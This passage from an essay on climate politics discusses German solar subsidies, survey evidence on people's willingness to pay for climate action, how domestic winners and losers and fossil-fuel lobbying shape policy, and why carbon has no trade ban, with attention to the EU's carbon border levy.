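A different weakness of the prediction is that the cheap technology came from policies that were expensive at first. A German law of 2000 guaranteed high prices to anyone who fed solar power into the grid, and households paid for this through a surcharge on their bills. At its peak in 2017, the surcharge was about €240 a year for a family using 3,500 kilowatt-hours. The guaranteed market helped manufacturers, increasingly in China, to expand and cut their costs, which now benefits buyers everywhere. Germany produces less than 2% of the world's emissions, so most of the climate benefit of cheaper panels goes to other countries. German politicians also hoped to create jobs, and many voters may not have known what the surcharge was for. Even so, a democracy paid for two decades for something that everyone else could use for nothing, contrary to what free-riding theory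 predicts.

Cheap electricity does less for steel, cement, aviation and cattle. It also does not close a coal plant that somebody has already paid for.

### Willing to give one per cent

Surveys can test whether people care too little about climate change. *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (Andre, Boneva et al., 2024) reports the answers of almost 130,000 people in 125 countries, collected as part of a worldwide Gallup poll. Of those asked, 69% said they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, and another 6% said they would give a smaller amount. Some 89% wanted their government to do more. The share willing to give 1% was lower in rich countries than in poor ones, at 48% in the United States and 80% in China.

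The researchers also asked people how many of their fellow citizens would give 1%. The average guess was 43%, 26 percentage points too low, and people underestimated one another in all 125 countries. People who expected more of others were also more willing themselves. This fits the idea that many people are conditional cooperators, who give if they expect others to. Hauser and colleagues thought a binding vote reassured such people in the intergenerational goods game. If many people do cooperate conditionally, better information about others' willingness could raise contributions without changing anybody's values. Some of the gap may be a product of the method, since people with no idea of the answer tend to guess near the middle.

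The main objection is that people can say yes to an interviewer without having to pay anything. In a 2023 poll by AP-NORC, an American research centre, only 38% of Americans said they would accept a monthly charge of one dollar on their energy bills to combat climate change. For a typical American household, 1% of income is more than $60 a month. It seems unlikely that more people would pay the larger sum, so the answers probably depend on whether the question makes people think of a cause, as "fighting global warming" does, or a tax, as a charge on the bill does.

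In an earlier experiment, Andre and his colleagues asked some 8,000 Americans to divide $450 between themselves and a charity that offsets emissions, and carried out the choices of a randomly selected few. On average, people gave away about half. Donations rose modestly when the researchers told some of them how many Americans try to fight global warming. However, a windfall is easier to share than a salary, and most participants knew their choice was unlikely to count. The amount rich countries give in aid is a more sobering measure of what voters will accept spending on strangers. The survey is good evidence that people want somebody to act, but weak evidence of how much they would pay.

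### Winners and losers

If most people want action, something must be keeping their governments from taking it. Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) think it is conflict within countries. Climate policy helps some groups, such as wind turbine makers, and hurts others, such as coal miners and oil companies, and a country's policy depends on which side holds power. They find that governments have adopted climate policies regardless of what other countries did and whether or not a treaty dealt with free riding. Europe, for example, continued its efforts after the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol.

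The simplest free-riding theory does not predict that countries will match each other's efforts either, so how much a country does is better evidence than whether it copies its neighbours. A purely self-interested government would count only the damage at home. The first Trump administration did that, as the theory predicts, and reduced the official American estimate of the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide from around $50 to between $1 and $7, partly by also using a higher discount rate. Free riding cannot explain British policy. Britain produces about 1% of the world's emissions, so it should have had even less interest in cutting them. Yet the House of Commons passed the Climate Change Act in 2008 by 463 votes to 3, and since 2021 British officials have valued a tonne at about £245 when they assess policies, based on the cost of meeting the country's targets.

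The distribution explanation fits Britain better. Its coal industry employed more than a million miners in the 1920s but only a few thousand by 2008, so most of the mining jobs that climate policy could have threatened were already gone. In the United States, coal and oil states have had enough senators to block or weaken every major climate law. A bill to cap American emissions passed the House by 219 votes to 212 in 2009 but never reached a vote in the Senate. The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode estimated that corporate lobbying reduced its chance of becoming law from 55% to 42%. Firms that expected to gain from the bill lobbied for it, but less effectively than those that expected to lose.

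Fossil-fuel companies also tried to influence public opinion. The historians of science Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes compared Exxon's and Mobil's research papers and internal documents with the opinion pieces they bought in the *New York Times*. About 80% of the papers and documents acknowledged that human beings were warming the climate, while 81% of the newspaper pieces cast doubt on it. In 2023 Supran, Oreskes and the climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf found that between 63% and 83% of the warming projections by Exxon's own scientists from 1977 to 2003 were accurate. ExxonMobil has rejected such findings as selective. In 1998 a group convened by the American Petroleum Institute planned a campaign and wrote in its memo that the campaign would succeed when average citizens "understand" the uncertainties in climate science.

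These campaigns succeeded partly because of the traits Persson describes. He expects uncertainty to encourage wishful thinking, and the industry to exploit it. The distribution and motive explanations therefore overlap, since a company can hardly create doubt about an immediate, obvious harm. But the campaigns cannot be the whole explanation, because emissions also grew in countries where hardly anyone denied the science.

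A more recent American reversal does not fit the distribution explanation well. After taxes and caps had failed, Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act in 2022, which offered large subsidies for clean energy. Its supporters hoped that people who benefited from the new factories would defend the law, and most of the investment went to Republican-held districts. In July 2025 a Republican Congress ended or shortened most of the subsidies anyway. Party loyalty and the wish to pay for tax cuts outweighed local jobs, at least where the factories were new and had few workers.

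### Why carbon has no trade ban

The Montreal Protocol discouraged countries from staying outside it by banning members from trading with them in a few chemicals and the products that contained them. A similar ban for carbon would have to cover nearly all goods, because almost every factory burns fossil fuel or buys electricity from someone who does. Customs officers could not tell how much carbon dioxide was emitted in making a car by inspecting it, so they would need to know how its steel was produced abroad. The threat of a ban would also be less believable, because a country that stopped trading with the United States or China would seriously harm itself, whereas members of the ozone treaty lost little by refusing to trade in refrigerators with outsiders.

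Nordhaus proposed a milder version in 2015. Each country in a climate club would charge its own polluters at least an agreed carbon price, and all members would charge the same tariff on all goods from non-members. In his model, a tariff of a few per cent is enough to make most countries join at a carbon price of $25 a tonne. With a uniform tariff, members would not have to measure the carbon emitted in making each product. But the tariff breaks current trade rules, and outsiders could retaliate.

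The EU has tried something narrower, a Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism that took full legal effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to imported cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. Importers must buy certificates at the price European producers pay to emit, minus any carbon price already paid in the country of production. Making a tonne of steel with coal emits about two tonnes of carbon dioxide, so at €80 per tonne of carbon dioxide the full charge would be about €160. Importers pay far less for now, because the EU is phasing in the charge until 2034 as it withdraws the free permits its own steelmakers receive.

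The EU's border levy gives other governments a reason to price carbon themselves, because they can keep money that would otherwise go to the EU. Turkey, which sells much of its steel to Europe, passed a law in 2025 to create a carbon market, and Britain plans a border charge from 2027. If more large markets follow, exporters will have fewer places to sell high-emission steel without paying, and the pressure on other countries to join will grow with each new member, as it did with the ozone treaty.

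In its present form the levy is too small to do that. UNCTAD, a UN trade agency, estimated in 2021 that it would cut world emissions by about 0.1%, because most steel and cement never crosses the EU's border and most emissions come from other sources. Unlike the Montreal Protocol, the levy also does not help poorer countries to comply, because its proceeds stay in Europe. Chatterjee and Kung record that many developing countries complained in Antalya about the levy as a unilateral trade measure, and about climate finance. Washington objected to the levy too, and in August 2025, as part of a wider trade deal, the EU promised the United States more flexibility in how it applies the levy.
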